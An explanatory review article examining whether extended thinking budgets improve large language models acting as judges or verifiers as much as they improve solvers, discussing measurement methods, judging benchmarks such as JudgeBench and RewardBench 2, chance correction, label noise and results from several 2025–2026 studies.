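# Whether extended thinking budgets improve judging as much as solving

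## What is a thinking budget for a judge, and how is its effect measured?

Many current large language models write private reasoning before they answer. A thinking budget is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that this reasoning may contain. More reasoning usually helps models with mathematics and code, and most developers now offer some control over the amount.

A model that grades another model's work is a judge, and a model that produces the answer itself is a solver. Much of the evidence that long reasoning helps comes from solvers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that the developers of the leading open models train reasoning on problems with checkable answers and do not explicitly train judging. The benefit may carry over to judging fully or only in part.

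### What a judge does

The most common format is the pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives a question and two answers and names the better one. Zhang and colleagues, whose instructions are typical, told their judges to be impartial, weigh factors such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain the comparison, and finish with a letter for the winner. A best-of-four test adds two more wrong candidates. The judge either receives all four answers together and picks one, or scores each separately from 1 to 10, with the highest score winning.

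Other judges, called verifiers, look at a single answer. Some pass or fail it, sometimes by comparing it with a known correct solution (a reference answer). Others mark each step of a solution and have to find where the argument breaks. The format affects how easily a judge can be right by luck. In a comparison, one visible blunder settles the choice, and a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as a bias towards the more detailed one. Being right by luck is much harder in step marking. The format also changes how many tokens a judge can use in total. Marking four answers separately takes four calls to the model, so a limit of 1,000 tokens per call allows 4,000 per question, against 1,000 when the judge picks from all four at once.

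How well this works matters to people who supervise AI systems, because judges score models in evaluations, supply the reward signal in training, and select among candidate answers before a user sees any. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) warn that judges could become a bottleneck, because drawing many answers from a solver raises the chance that one is right, but a person or model still has to find it.

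*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's quality matters. In the study, 113 reward models (judges that output a number and no written verdict) chose among sixteen candidate answers to questions from seven standard tests. Their scores as judges correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The correlation was weaker in reinforcement learning, where reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good models.

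If a tenfold larger thinking budget makes solvers much better but judges only slightly better, each increase in computing power produces more work that nobody can check well. If judging improves as much as solving, supervisors can also use the added computing power to check that work better.

### Three ways of varying the reasoning

The simplest experiment switches reasoning on or off in one model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a switch in Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The developers trained the model on some examples with reasoning and some with an empty thinking block. To switch reasoning off, the software places an empty block at the start of the response, and the model answers directly. The weights stay the same, which removes the largest difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary one.

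The prompt may change when reasoning is turned on, though. In Qwen3 the two versions differ only by the empty block, but other models receive an extra flag or line of instructions. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of decisions about images and video, tested the effect of this difference by giving several models the thinking prompt but allowing them no thinking. Where that prompt differed from the ordinary one, the models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate than with thinking off, although they wrote no reasoning tokens in either condition. Anyone who used the thinking prompt with zero tokens as the baseline would have mistakenly attributed those points to reasoning.

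Experimenters also introduce differences between the two modes. Zhang and colleagues describe their prompts as identical in format across modes, yet their printed templates ask for "a short explanation" with reasoning off and "an explanation" with it on. The difference in wording probably matters little, but the templates show that a judge with reasoning off still compares the answers in writing before it gives a verdict, so the contrast is between a little reasoning and a lot. In that experiment, the reasoning mode used roughly six times as many tokens in the two larger models.

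Some reasoning models have no setting that turns thinking off, so researchers fill in the thinking block themselves. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) filled it with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished. A model that wasn't trained on this format may do worse for reasons unrelated to the missing reasoning.

The second method is an effort setting. OpenAI's values range, depending on the model, from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", and the company describes the setting as one that "guides the model on how much to think". The setting doesn't fix the number of tokens. The same level can produce a few hundred tokens on an easy comparison and many thousands on a hard one, so a result at "high" effort applies only to the model and questions tested. The prompt changes here too, at least in Claude models, where the software writes the effort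 value into it, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Adaptive thinking*. An instruction to work harder could plausibly change the style or caution of a verdict as well as the length of the reasoning.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, handle this more carefully than most. They study how thinking changes the way models read words such as "some" and "or", but their method also applies to judging. They used models with effort levels only if the reasoning got longer at each level on separate test items. They treat switches and effort levels as comparisons between modes, and base their claims about the amount of thinking only on hard limits.

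The third method, a hard limit, gives the closest control. The software counts the reasoning tokens and, at the limit, closes the thinking block and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. In Qwen3, the software also inserts a sentence about the user's limited time. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the ability to answer from unfinished reasoning emerged without explicit training. Because the inserted sentence hints at time pressure, Kou and colleagues also tested a version without it. At 1,024 tokens, the two versions gave similar results in Qwen3-8B, with shifts of 21.8 and 24.4 points.

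Truncation itself is a bigger problem, because reasoning that is cut short can shift answers in the opposite direction from the finished chain. In the same model, 128 tokens of thinking raised the share of answers that read "some" as "not all" by 37.2 points over no thinking, while 1,024 tokens lowered it by 21.8. A judge could make a similar mistake if it reached the limit after finding a flaw in the first answer but before reading the second closely.

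Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, put numbers on the damage for solvers. They tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with a cap that covered the reasoning and the answer together. Accuracy under a cap is then a weighted average:

accuracy = F × x + (1 − F) × y

Accuracy under a token cap is Fx + (1 − F)y, where F is the share of responses that finish within the cap, x is the accuracy of those that finish, and y is the accuracy of those that are cut off. At a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished. Of these, 99.0% were correct, compared with 31.8% of those cut off, so overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8, or 56.9%. With thinking off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same cap. Accuracy with thinking on matched accuracy with thinking off only when the cap reached 2,048 tokens.

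The 99.0% calls for some caution because the problems that a model finishes quickly are probably the easy ones. Still, the decomposition shows that when a curve climbs as the cap rises, part of the climb, and sometimes most of it, comes from fewer interrupted responses. That part is little evidence about the value of longer thought. A comparison of judges and solvers under one cap has the same problem whenever one task naturally needs longer reasoning than the other.

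Generous limits have the opposite problem, because models leave them unused. A budget is only a maximum, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told developers in 2025 that Claude might not use all of it, especially above 32,000 tokens. If an experimenter doubles such a budget and accuracy stays flat, the judge may have reached saturation, the point where more reasoning brings no measurable gain, or it may have written no more reasoning than before. Only the number of tokens actually written can distinguish these cases, so Kou and colleagues plot their results against that number.

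Removing the limit also causes problems. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that small Qwen thinking models sometimes never closed their reasoning and scored near zero as a result, so it used an admittedly arbitrary cap of 32,000 tokens.

With the strongest commercial models, researchers often can no longer choose among the three controls. Anthropic has deprecated fixed token budgets, and Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject them. Anthropic also says that Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests to switch thinking off, and *Adaptive thinking*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, lists both restrictions for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their 5.1 successors. That leaves the effort setting, the least exact of the three. Clean measurements of how much accuracy changes for a given increase in reasoning tokens therefore come mostly from open-weight or older models.

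### How the main benchmarks score a judge

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need answers whose quality they already know. Tan and colleagues started from existing tests with known solutions, including university-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests. They drew several responses to each question from one model, GPT-4o, and kept only the questions it had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. For each of these questions, they paired an objectively correct response with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, their style offers few clues about which is correct. The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

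This recipe produces pairs that are hard to judge, especially for the model that wrote the responses. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 64.3% accurate on the GPT-4o pairs but only 44.8% accurate on its own.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so JudgeBench presents each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The judge earns the point if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. Tan and colleagues give 50% as the score from guessing, but that is true only of a judge that sticks to the same guess in both orders. A judge that guesses separately each time picks the correct response twice on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. This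 helps to explain how one judge, PandaLM, could score 13% on a test with two options. Because the score depends partly on consistency, thinking can raise it by making the judge better at identifying the correct response or merely by making it more consistent.

The original *RewardBench* (2024) has 2,984 cases across chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each case pairs a prompt with one better and one worse answer. The judge gets a case right by scoring the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

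Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In all but one category, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Category | Prompts | What the judge has to detect | How the builders settled the labels |
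|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Errors of fact, some of them planted | Two language models had to agree; spot checks |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A broken constraint, such as a forbidden letter | Programs tested the constraint; manual check |
| Math | 183 | Wrong solutions, from school to college level | Majority vote of model answers; manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Compliance or refusal in the wrong place | Model grading against rubrics; manual check of every item |
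| Focus | 495 | Answers that drift off the question | Off-topic answers made on purpose; manual check of the method only |
| Ties | 102 | Any wrong answer ranked above a right one | Written and checked by hand |

The Ties category differs from the others because its questions have several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. Its score also depends on whether the judge separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply than it separates right answers from each other. The overall result is an unweighted average of the six category scores, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 in Focus.

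Accuracy figures on RewardBench 2 may not be directly comparable between papers, because papers use different scoring rules. Under the original rules, guessing on a best-of-four question gives 25%. Malik and colleagues let a language-model judge either pick one of the four answers or mark each from 1 to 10, with partial credit when the right answer shares the top mark, and they report the better of the two results. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties subset, which leaves 1,763 prompts, and has the judge pick from four shuffled answers. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) have the judge mark each answer separately and count every tie for first place as an error. Ties occur in 20.4% of cases in their baseline, and random marks would score about 20% under this rule. Zhang and colleagues turn the benchmark into pairs, where guessing gives 50%.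 They also use 620 JudgeBench pairs, a number that matches the GPT-4o and Claude sets combined.

### Correcting for guessing

A standard adjustment puts such scores on one scale. Let a be the accuracy and c the score from guessing. Chance-corrected accuracy is

(a − c) / (1 − c)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The formula comes from a simple picture. Suppose the judge really knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula.

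Suppose longer thinking raises a solver's accuracy from 40% to 60% on problems where a blind guess has almost no chance of being right, so c is 0. It also raises a pairwise judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% on answers to the same problems. Corrected for chance, the two gains are equal, although the solver's raw gain is twice as large. With c at 0.5, the judge rises from (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40 to (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. A judge that solved each problem again and tossed a coin when it failed would also be expected to score 70% and then 80%.

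The correction is accurate only if c is. Solvers can guess too. On a multiple-choice exam with ten options, c is 0.1, and the same rise from 40% to 60% is corrected to a rise from 0.33 to 0.56. On JudgeBench, a score of 70% corrects to 0.40 if the judge guesses the same response in both orders (c = 0.5) and to 0.60 if it guesses independently in each order (c = 0.25). A judge that does not know the answer can also do worse than chance when the wrong answer is attractive, as the selection of JudgeBench pairs tends to ensure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 44.8% on its own pairs corrects to a negative number if c is 0.5, and a share of questions known cannot be negative.

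The share of errors that thinking removes doesn't depend on the guessing score c, because the correction divides every error rate by the same 1 − c. The solver's errors fall from 60% to 40% and the judge's from 30% to 20%, so thinking removes a third of the errors in both cases. This share is a useful second figure when the guessing score is in doubt.

### Wrong labels and small samples

Label errors limit the accuracy a judge can score on a benchmark. If 5% of the labels in a pairwise test are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%. Label errors also make improvements look smaller. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy p has a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)p. With 5% of labels wrong, a true rise from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 77% to 86%. A judge that seems to stop improving in the low nineties may be near the highest score the labels allow.

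Real label errors are unlikely to be random, and they could penalize long reasoning in particular. For the Factuality category of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge which answer was accurate, and removed the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. If both models made the same mistake, the item stayed in with a wrong label, and a judge that thought long enough to notice the mistake would be marked wrong. JudgeBench's labels are more reliable because they come from known solutions, but Tan and colleagues still found that the automatic checker had rejected some correct responses over formatting. They had a second model grade every response and removed those on which the two graders disagreed.

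The measurement is also subject to sampling error. On 200 items, a judge with a true accuracy of 80% will score between about 74% and 86% in 95 of 100 samples. Running both settings on the same items helps, because the difference in accuracy then depends only on the items where the verdict changes. If longer thinking changes the result on 20 of the 200, correcting 12 and spoiling 8, the net gain is four items, or two percentage points. A fair coin tossed 20 times comes up heads at least 12 times about once in four tries, so a gain this size could easily be due to chance.

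Full benchmarks measure accuracy more precisely, but small gains are still hard to detect. Lail and Markham report a margin of error of ±2.1 points for a single judge's accuracy on about 1,750 prompts. At 75% accuracy, the margin is about ±4.5 points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs and about ±13 on its 42 coding pairs. If longer thinking changes one result in ten, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain requires about 2,000 items. A one-point gain requires about 8,000, more than JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench combined.

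## Does a judge that reasons beat the same judge that does not?

The first large sign that reasoning helps judges came from a comparison between different models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to write long private reasoning. Tan and colleagues tested them as judges on JudgeBench alongside GPT-4o, which does no such reasoning. GPT-4o scored 56.57%, o1-mini 65.71% and o1-preview 75.43%. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about 26 points in both coding and reasoning, 16 in knowledge and 11 in mathematics, where GPT-4o already scored 75%.

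Private reasoning probably explains only part of this lead. The models also differ in their training, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.29% without private reasoning, almost the same as o1-mini. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it had written the answers it was judging. It still did some reasoning in writing, because the shared prompt told every judge to answer the question itself before comparing the two candidates. With a simpler prompt that asked for a preference and no explanation, GPT-4o scored 50.86%, almost six points lower. The written reasoning may account for that gap, although the net difference is only 20 pairs out of 350.

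### The same model in two modes

To hold the model constant, Zhang and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) as judges with thinking on and with thinking off. They also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Share of errors removed | Tokens, compared with no reasoning |
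|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.04% | 78.35% | 28% | 19.1 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.96% | 86.50% | 25% | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.20% | 87.86% | 32% | 6.4 times |
| Llama 8B pair | 67.32% | 79.93% | 39% | 4.1 times |

Reasoning helped every judge. Among the three Qwen3 models, the smallest gained the most points, but it also had the most errors to correct. Reasoning removed between a quarter and a third of each model's errors. The gain between the two Llama models was larger, at 12.6 points, but they have different weights, so that figure also includes the effects of anything else DeepSeek's training changed.

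The Qwen3 accuracies are averages over JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench, the test data of the study's main experiment. Zhang and colleagues don't break these averages down by benchmark or say how they weighted the three. The weighting matters because the benchmarks differ so much in size and difficulty. If every pair counts equally, the original RewardBench gets 56% of the weight and the much harder JudgeBench only 12%.

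Replacing the smallest judge with a larger model raised the score more than adding reasoning did. Qwen3-4B without reasoning scored 81.96%, more than three points above Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning. The larger model needs a little over twice the computation per token, but reasoning made the smaller one write 19 times as many tokens, so the larger judge probably used less computation overall.

On all three benchmarks, reasoning brought the largest gains per token in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge, the gains were small, and some judges became less accurate. Both categories are substantial, with knowledge questions making up half of the JudgeBench pairs and safety about a quarter of each version of RewardBench.

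### How reasoning changes a verdict

Zhang and colleagues give three cases that illustrate the differences. One is a mathematics problem about how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the response with the more detailed explanation, although that response had the wrong count for 49, which has two factors of 7. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation itself, got 7 + 1 = 8, and chose the other response.

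The judge compared two responses to a question about why Mars looks red, one naming iron oxide and the other copper oxide. It identified the mistake both with and without reasoning.

On a medical multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork, reasoning turned the judge's right verdict into a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to reasoning that widens the evaluation to irrelevant considerations, but the excerpts from the two verdicts suggest another cause. With reasoning on, the judge decided that option I was correct and rejected the response that had chosen D, the option that the benchmark counts as right. With reasoning off, the judge reached the right verdict without settling the medical question. It called D, G and I all correct, and preferred the response that chose D because it was more detailed and committed to one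 option.

A judge that works out the answer will make this kind of mistake whenever its own answer is wrong. Reasoning can still improve average accuracy even if these mistakes are common, but a judge that reasons only when it helps could do better. Zhang and colleagues built one by training a small network, called a router, to decide from the question and the two responses whether to turn reasoning on. With the Llama pair, the router reached 80.87% accuracy using 2.9 times as many tokens as the non-reasoning judge. Keeping reasoning always on reached 79.93% using 4.1 times as many. The accuracy gain is less than a percentage point, so the reduction in tokens is the more solid result.

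The judges could not reliably decide when to reason. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3 models of three sizes, with reasoning off, whether they needed to reason about each comparison. All three answered yes more than 99% of the time.

### Where small judges gain

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using the original RewardBench and Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They showed the judge every pair in both orders and used the same prompt with and without thinking. Thinking raised average accuracy across the four categories by between 10 and 11 points at every size. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 89.7%.

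The results for that model show where the improvement came from. The two middle columns give the share of items the judge got right in only one mode.

| Category | Accuracy, thinking off → on | Right only with thinking | Right only without | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.11% → 96.09% | 2.66% | 1.82% | 1.47 times |
| Chat Hard | 60.09% → 78.78% | 22.53% | 3.96% | 1.87 times |
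| Safety | 84.19% → 87.70% | 6.15% | 2.70% | 1.50 times |
| Reasoning | 77.06% → 96.08% | 16.58% | 1.72% | 2.45 times |

In the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code, thinking corrected almost ten verdicts for each one it spoiled. In ordinary chat it corrected three for every two it spoiled, so the net benefit was small. The gain in Reasoning is large, but the figures for it are inconsistent. The overlap between modes implies a gain of 14.9 points, while the accuracies imply 19.0. Jayarao and colleagues may have weighted mathematics and code differently in the two calculations.

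Thinking made Qwen3-4B a more accurate judge as well as a more consistent one. On a sample of RewardBench pairs, it gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 76.4% of Reasoning pairs without thinking and on 96.4% with it. A judge whose verdict flips with the order is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the sample is typical, thinking cut the share of flipped pairs from about 24% to 4%, and the share that the judge got wrong in both orders from about 11% to 2%. Thinking also made the judge less susceptible to padding. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the wrong answers, the judge kept its verdict in 83.5% of cases with thinking and 73.9% without.

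The pattern held outside English. On a sample from a 23-language version of RewardBench, thinking raised the 4B model's average from 75.6% to 84.5%. The model gained 20 points in Reasoning and 11 in Chat Hard, but did not improve in ordinary chat.

Such gains are easy to show on RewardBench, however. Tan and colleagues report that the strongest models already reached 97% on its mathematics and coding pairs, and suspect that developers had trained on some of the underlying data. A small judge that improves to 96% there may improve much less on pairs as hard as those in JudgeBench. Qwen3-4B gained 10.5 points in this study but 4.5 on Zhang and colleagues' broader set, so the gain can vary for the same model.

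### Why one study reports twice the cost and the other six times

Jayarao and colleagues report that thinking multiplies the 4B model's resource use by 1.8, averaged over the categories. Zhang and colleagues report a factor of 6.3 for the same model. Most of the difference comes from what each group counted.

Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens the judge generated, while Jayarao and colleagues estimated the model's total computation, including reading the question and both answers. When the judge did not think, reading took about four-fifths of that total. At that ratio, a judge that writes six times as much only doubles its total computation, from 5 units (4 for reading and 1 for writing) to 10. For writing alone, the 4B model's computation rose by a factor of between 3.6 (in Safety) and 7.3 (in Reasoning), close to Zhang and colleagues' figure.

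For a user, the larger ratio is usually more realistic. A model reads a prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time, so thinking adds more to the waiting time than the arithmetic suggests. Providers also generally charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

The choice of test items accounts for some of the remaining difference. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, thinking multiplied Qwen3-4B's tokens by 3.4 on safety prompts and by 11.2 on general instructions. Their figure of 19 for the 1.7B model is still hard to reconcile with Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, in which the computation that model used to write its output rose about ninefold at most.

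### When the judge already has the answer

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave each judge a question, the reference answer and one model-written solution, and asked it to call the solution correct or incorrect. With the reference answer supplied, the judge did not have to work out the right answer itself, as a judge of mathematics otherwise must. The questions came from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. A program set the true labels by comparing each solution's final answer with the reference.

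The judge had 10 tokens in the quick condition, enough for a one-word verdict, and up to 8,192 tokens to reason in the other. Thirteen models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, could work under both limits, and each made 64,824 judgments per limit. Among the Qwen3 models, reasoning helped larger judges less, and beyond some size it made their judgments worse.

| Judge | 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens | Change in points |
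|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | +8.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% | +1.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | +0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.96% | 87.43% | −1.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −1.58 |

The best result in the whole experiment, 89.55%, came from Microsoft's Phi-4 with 10 tokens. With the longer limit it fell to 87.17%.

The losses were concentrated in mathematics, where the other two studies found the largest gains. Quick verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones in mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges, and reasoned verdicts were more accurate on general tasks, also for 8 of 13. Laddha and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to the simplicity of the task, because a judge that has the reference answer only has to match a number or an expression.

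The prompts may also have contributed. The quick prompt told the judge to focus only on the final answer, which is what the program checked. A judge that reasons step by step may fail a solution with the right final answer because it finds a real flaw in the working, and the experiment counts that as an error. For Phi-4 and Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the loss in mathematics came from GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems, where both fell by more than six points. They lost about a point or less on the other two mathematics sets.

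The largest gain on a general task came from a model that scored unusually low without reasoning. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.43% to 94.55% with reasoning. Using only 10 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 93.84% on the same task and Phi-4 scored 93.92%, so reasoning brought Qwen3-4B to about the level that similar models reached without it.

Some of the other tasks may have had no room for a gain. Under both limits, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 79% and 80% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense the task requires. But a judge that has the reference answer should need little common sense, and the near-identical scores look more like a ceiling set by mistakes in the program's labels.

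Despite these complications, the contrast with the unaided judges is consistent with reasoning helping mainly by letting the judge work out the answer. Qwen3-8B gained 5.7 points from reasoning when it compared two answers without a reference, and lost 1.5 when it checked a single answer against the reference, though the change of format means the comparison isn't exact. Jayarao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. When they gave Qwen3-4B a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left thinking off, its average rose by 6.2 points, more than half of what thinking added.

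### The items that carry the gain

Mathematics and code account for much of the benefit, but the subject doesn't determine whether reasoning helps. In Jayarao and colleagues' results for the 4B model, Reasoning and Chat Hard together supply 89% of the average gain, and Chat Hard contains little mathematics. Many of its pairs set a plain answer against a polished one that solves a slightly different task or breaks an instruction. The judge can catch the fault by checking each answer against the request. Like mathematics and code problems, these pairs contain something to check that a quick reading tends to miss.

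Thinking also helps only if the judge is capable of judging the item. The 0.6B model gained about 19 points in ordinary chat, where the 4B model had almost nothing left to gain. In Chat Hard the 4B model gained more, and the 0.6B model improved by only two points, to 46.6%. Its score was below 50% because 7% of its replies there contained no usable verdict. Among the rest it was right about half the time, as it would be by guessing. As judges get stronger, the gain from thinking moves from easy items to harder ones. The average gain on a fixed benchmark will therefore shrink as the benchmark becomes easy for the model, even if thinking remains just as useful on harder material.

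Thinking helps much less when the judge lacks information. A model that doesn't know a medical fact cannot always derive it. In safety, the missing information is often the rule for deciding which response is better. Jayarao and colleagues gave the 4B judge a written rubric for each kind of safety item, and without thinking its accuracy rose from 84.19% to 95.34%, far above the 87.70% it reached by thinking without a rubric. The rubrics were generous help, since some stated outright that the correct behaviour was to refuse, but the result shows that giving this judge the policy improved its accuracy more than letting it reason for as long as it chose.

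The evidence is thinner for matters of taste. Laddha and colleagues compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason, as graders of open-ended text. On 80 conversations, the reasoning version agreed far better with the scores of two much larger models (rank correlation 0.57 against 0.21). On 1,600 summaries, it agreed slightly less well with human scores (0.48 against 0.52). The two versions differ in training, and agreeing with a larger model doesn't show that a score is right. *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models* likewise finds no single winner among standard and reasoning models as evaluators, with some better at structured reasoning tasks and others better suited to writing and roleplay.

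### What a switch cannot measure

An on/off comparison measures the total effect of the reasoning that a model chooses to write, but not how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B gained 5.7 points while writing 6.4 times as many tokens, and the two scores can't show when that gain occurred. If it all came in the first few hundred tokens, most of the remaining reasoning was wasted, and a larger budget would be too. If accuracy was still climbing when the model stopped, more reasoning might help. If accuracy had peaked earlier and then declined, a smaller budget would have produced a better judge.

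Dividing the gain by the extra tokens gives an average return, but a developer considering a larger budget needs to know the return on the next tokens. Sorting the verdicts by length wouldn't help either. Models tend to write most about the items they find hardest, so long reasoning can go together with low accuracy even when it helps. Measuring the return on additional tokens requires varying the amount of reasoning on the same items. Laddha and colleagues tested nothing between 10 and 8,192 tokens, and they leave limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens for later work.

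## What happens when a reasoning judge is given more tokens?

Several studies from 2026 run the same judge on the same items at different effort settings, rather than only with reasoning on and off. Most find that judging improves at the lower settings and then stops improving, although some judges keep getting better up to the highest setting available.

### Early gains and a plateau

*PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tests how well models judge answers about long video. Given a question about a collection of roughly 100 hours of video and two answers, the judge must pick the answer with the less serious visual errors. No current model can process 100 hours at once, so a search system selects the 64 half-minute clips that best match the question. The judge sees two frames from each clip, plus the sound or a transcript. The test has 630 pairs of answers, and guessing scores 50%. On a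 sample of 152 pairs, human annotators agreed with the intended verdict 93.0% of the time.

Islam and Song varied the effort of one judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite.

| Effort | Accuracy | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51.7% | 364 | $8.26 |
| Low | 59.2% | 1,035 | $8.79 |
| Medium | 59.5% | 1,447 | $9.11 |
| High | 59.7% | 1,948 | $9.50 |

At minimal effort, the judge did little better than chance. Low effort added 7.5 points, or about 47 pairs. High effort used almost twice as many output tokens as low effort but added only another half point, or three pairs, which could easily be luck. (Islam and Song write that output more than quintuples between low and high effort, but in their table that ratio is for the increase from minimal to high.) The cost rose by only 15% from minimal to high effort because most of it came from reading the prompts, which are each 84,000 tokens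 long.

Islam and Song attribute the plateau to missing evidence, which more reasoning cannot supply. They inspected 100 pairs that their four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61, the search system never found the deciding clip, and in about 15 it found the clip but the sampled frames missed the moment.

This can only be part of the explanation for Flash-Lite. When Islam and Song narrowed the search to the two segments that contained the evidence, Flash-Lite's accuracy rose to only 63.9%. It also reversed its verdict on roughly half of the pairs when the two answers swapped places. So Flash-Lite lacked evidence and also used it poorly, and reasoning beyond the low setting fixed neither problem.

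A smaller study found the same pattern. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked judges to estimate, step by step, how close an agent was to its goal in 2,454 recorded attempts at household tasks, online shopping, text games and similar problems. Their error measure runs from 0 (perfect correlation with true progress) to 1. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-14B's error from 0.424 to 0.349. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium lowered its error from 0.324 to 0.322.

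### Two judges of olympiad proofs

The plateau can also appear when the judge has a reference proof. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges an olympiad problem, a reference proof and a candidate proof. A human expert had already marked each candidate from 0 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass. The main measure is how often the judge's pass or fail matches the expert's. A rule that fails every proof would match the expert on 71.5% of the 200 proofs in the validation sample.

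On that sample, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and about 10,400 at high effort. It agreed with the experts on 84.0% of proofs at both settings. Ten of the 200 verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. The cost of grading the sample rose from $7.07 to $28.61. These results are compatible with a true gain or loss of up to about three percentage points, so they rule out a large benefit from the extra 8,000 tokens but not a small one.

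Unlike Gemini, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, improved substantially with more effort. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, its agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. Grayzel's pass counts imply that failing every proof would have scored about 68.5% on this sample, only 3.5 points below the judge at minimal effort. Corrected for this baseline in the same way as for guessing, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 0.11 to 0.49, while Gemini's was 0.44 on its own sample at both settings. The rise for GPT-OSS-120B is also much larger than its normal variation. In four runs at the highest effort on the validation sample, its agreement ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%.

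Grayzel concludes that the value of effort depends on the model. That may be right, but the two tests also cover different ranges of effort. GPT-OSS-120B started from minimal effort, while Gemini's lower setting already included 2,400 tokens of reasoning. Gemini might have shown a similar rise from a lower starting point, and GPT-OSS-120B might have made most of its gain well before the top setting. Grayzel gives no token counts or intermediate levels for GPT-OSS-120B, so the results don't show whether the difference comes from the models or from the ranges tested.

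At its highest effort, GPT-OSS-120B graded the 200 validation proofs for $0.32 and averaged 85.1% over the four runs. Money for this task would be better spent on raising the effort of the cheap model than that of the expensive one.

### A near tie that says little

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) made the broadest comparison of effort levels in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. They had ten models judge 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Each model judged every answer at low effort and at medium, its default, using three prompts of different lengths, which gave 18,000 verdicts per effort level. The judges were 96.4% accurate at low effort (644 errors) and 96.5% accurate at medium (623 errors).

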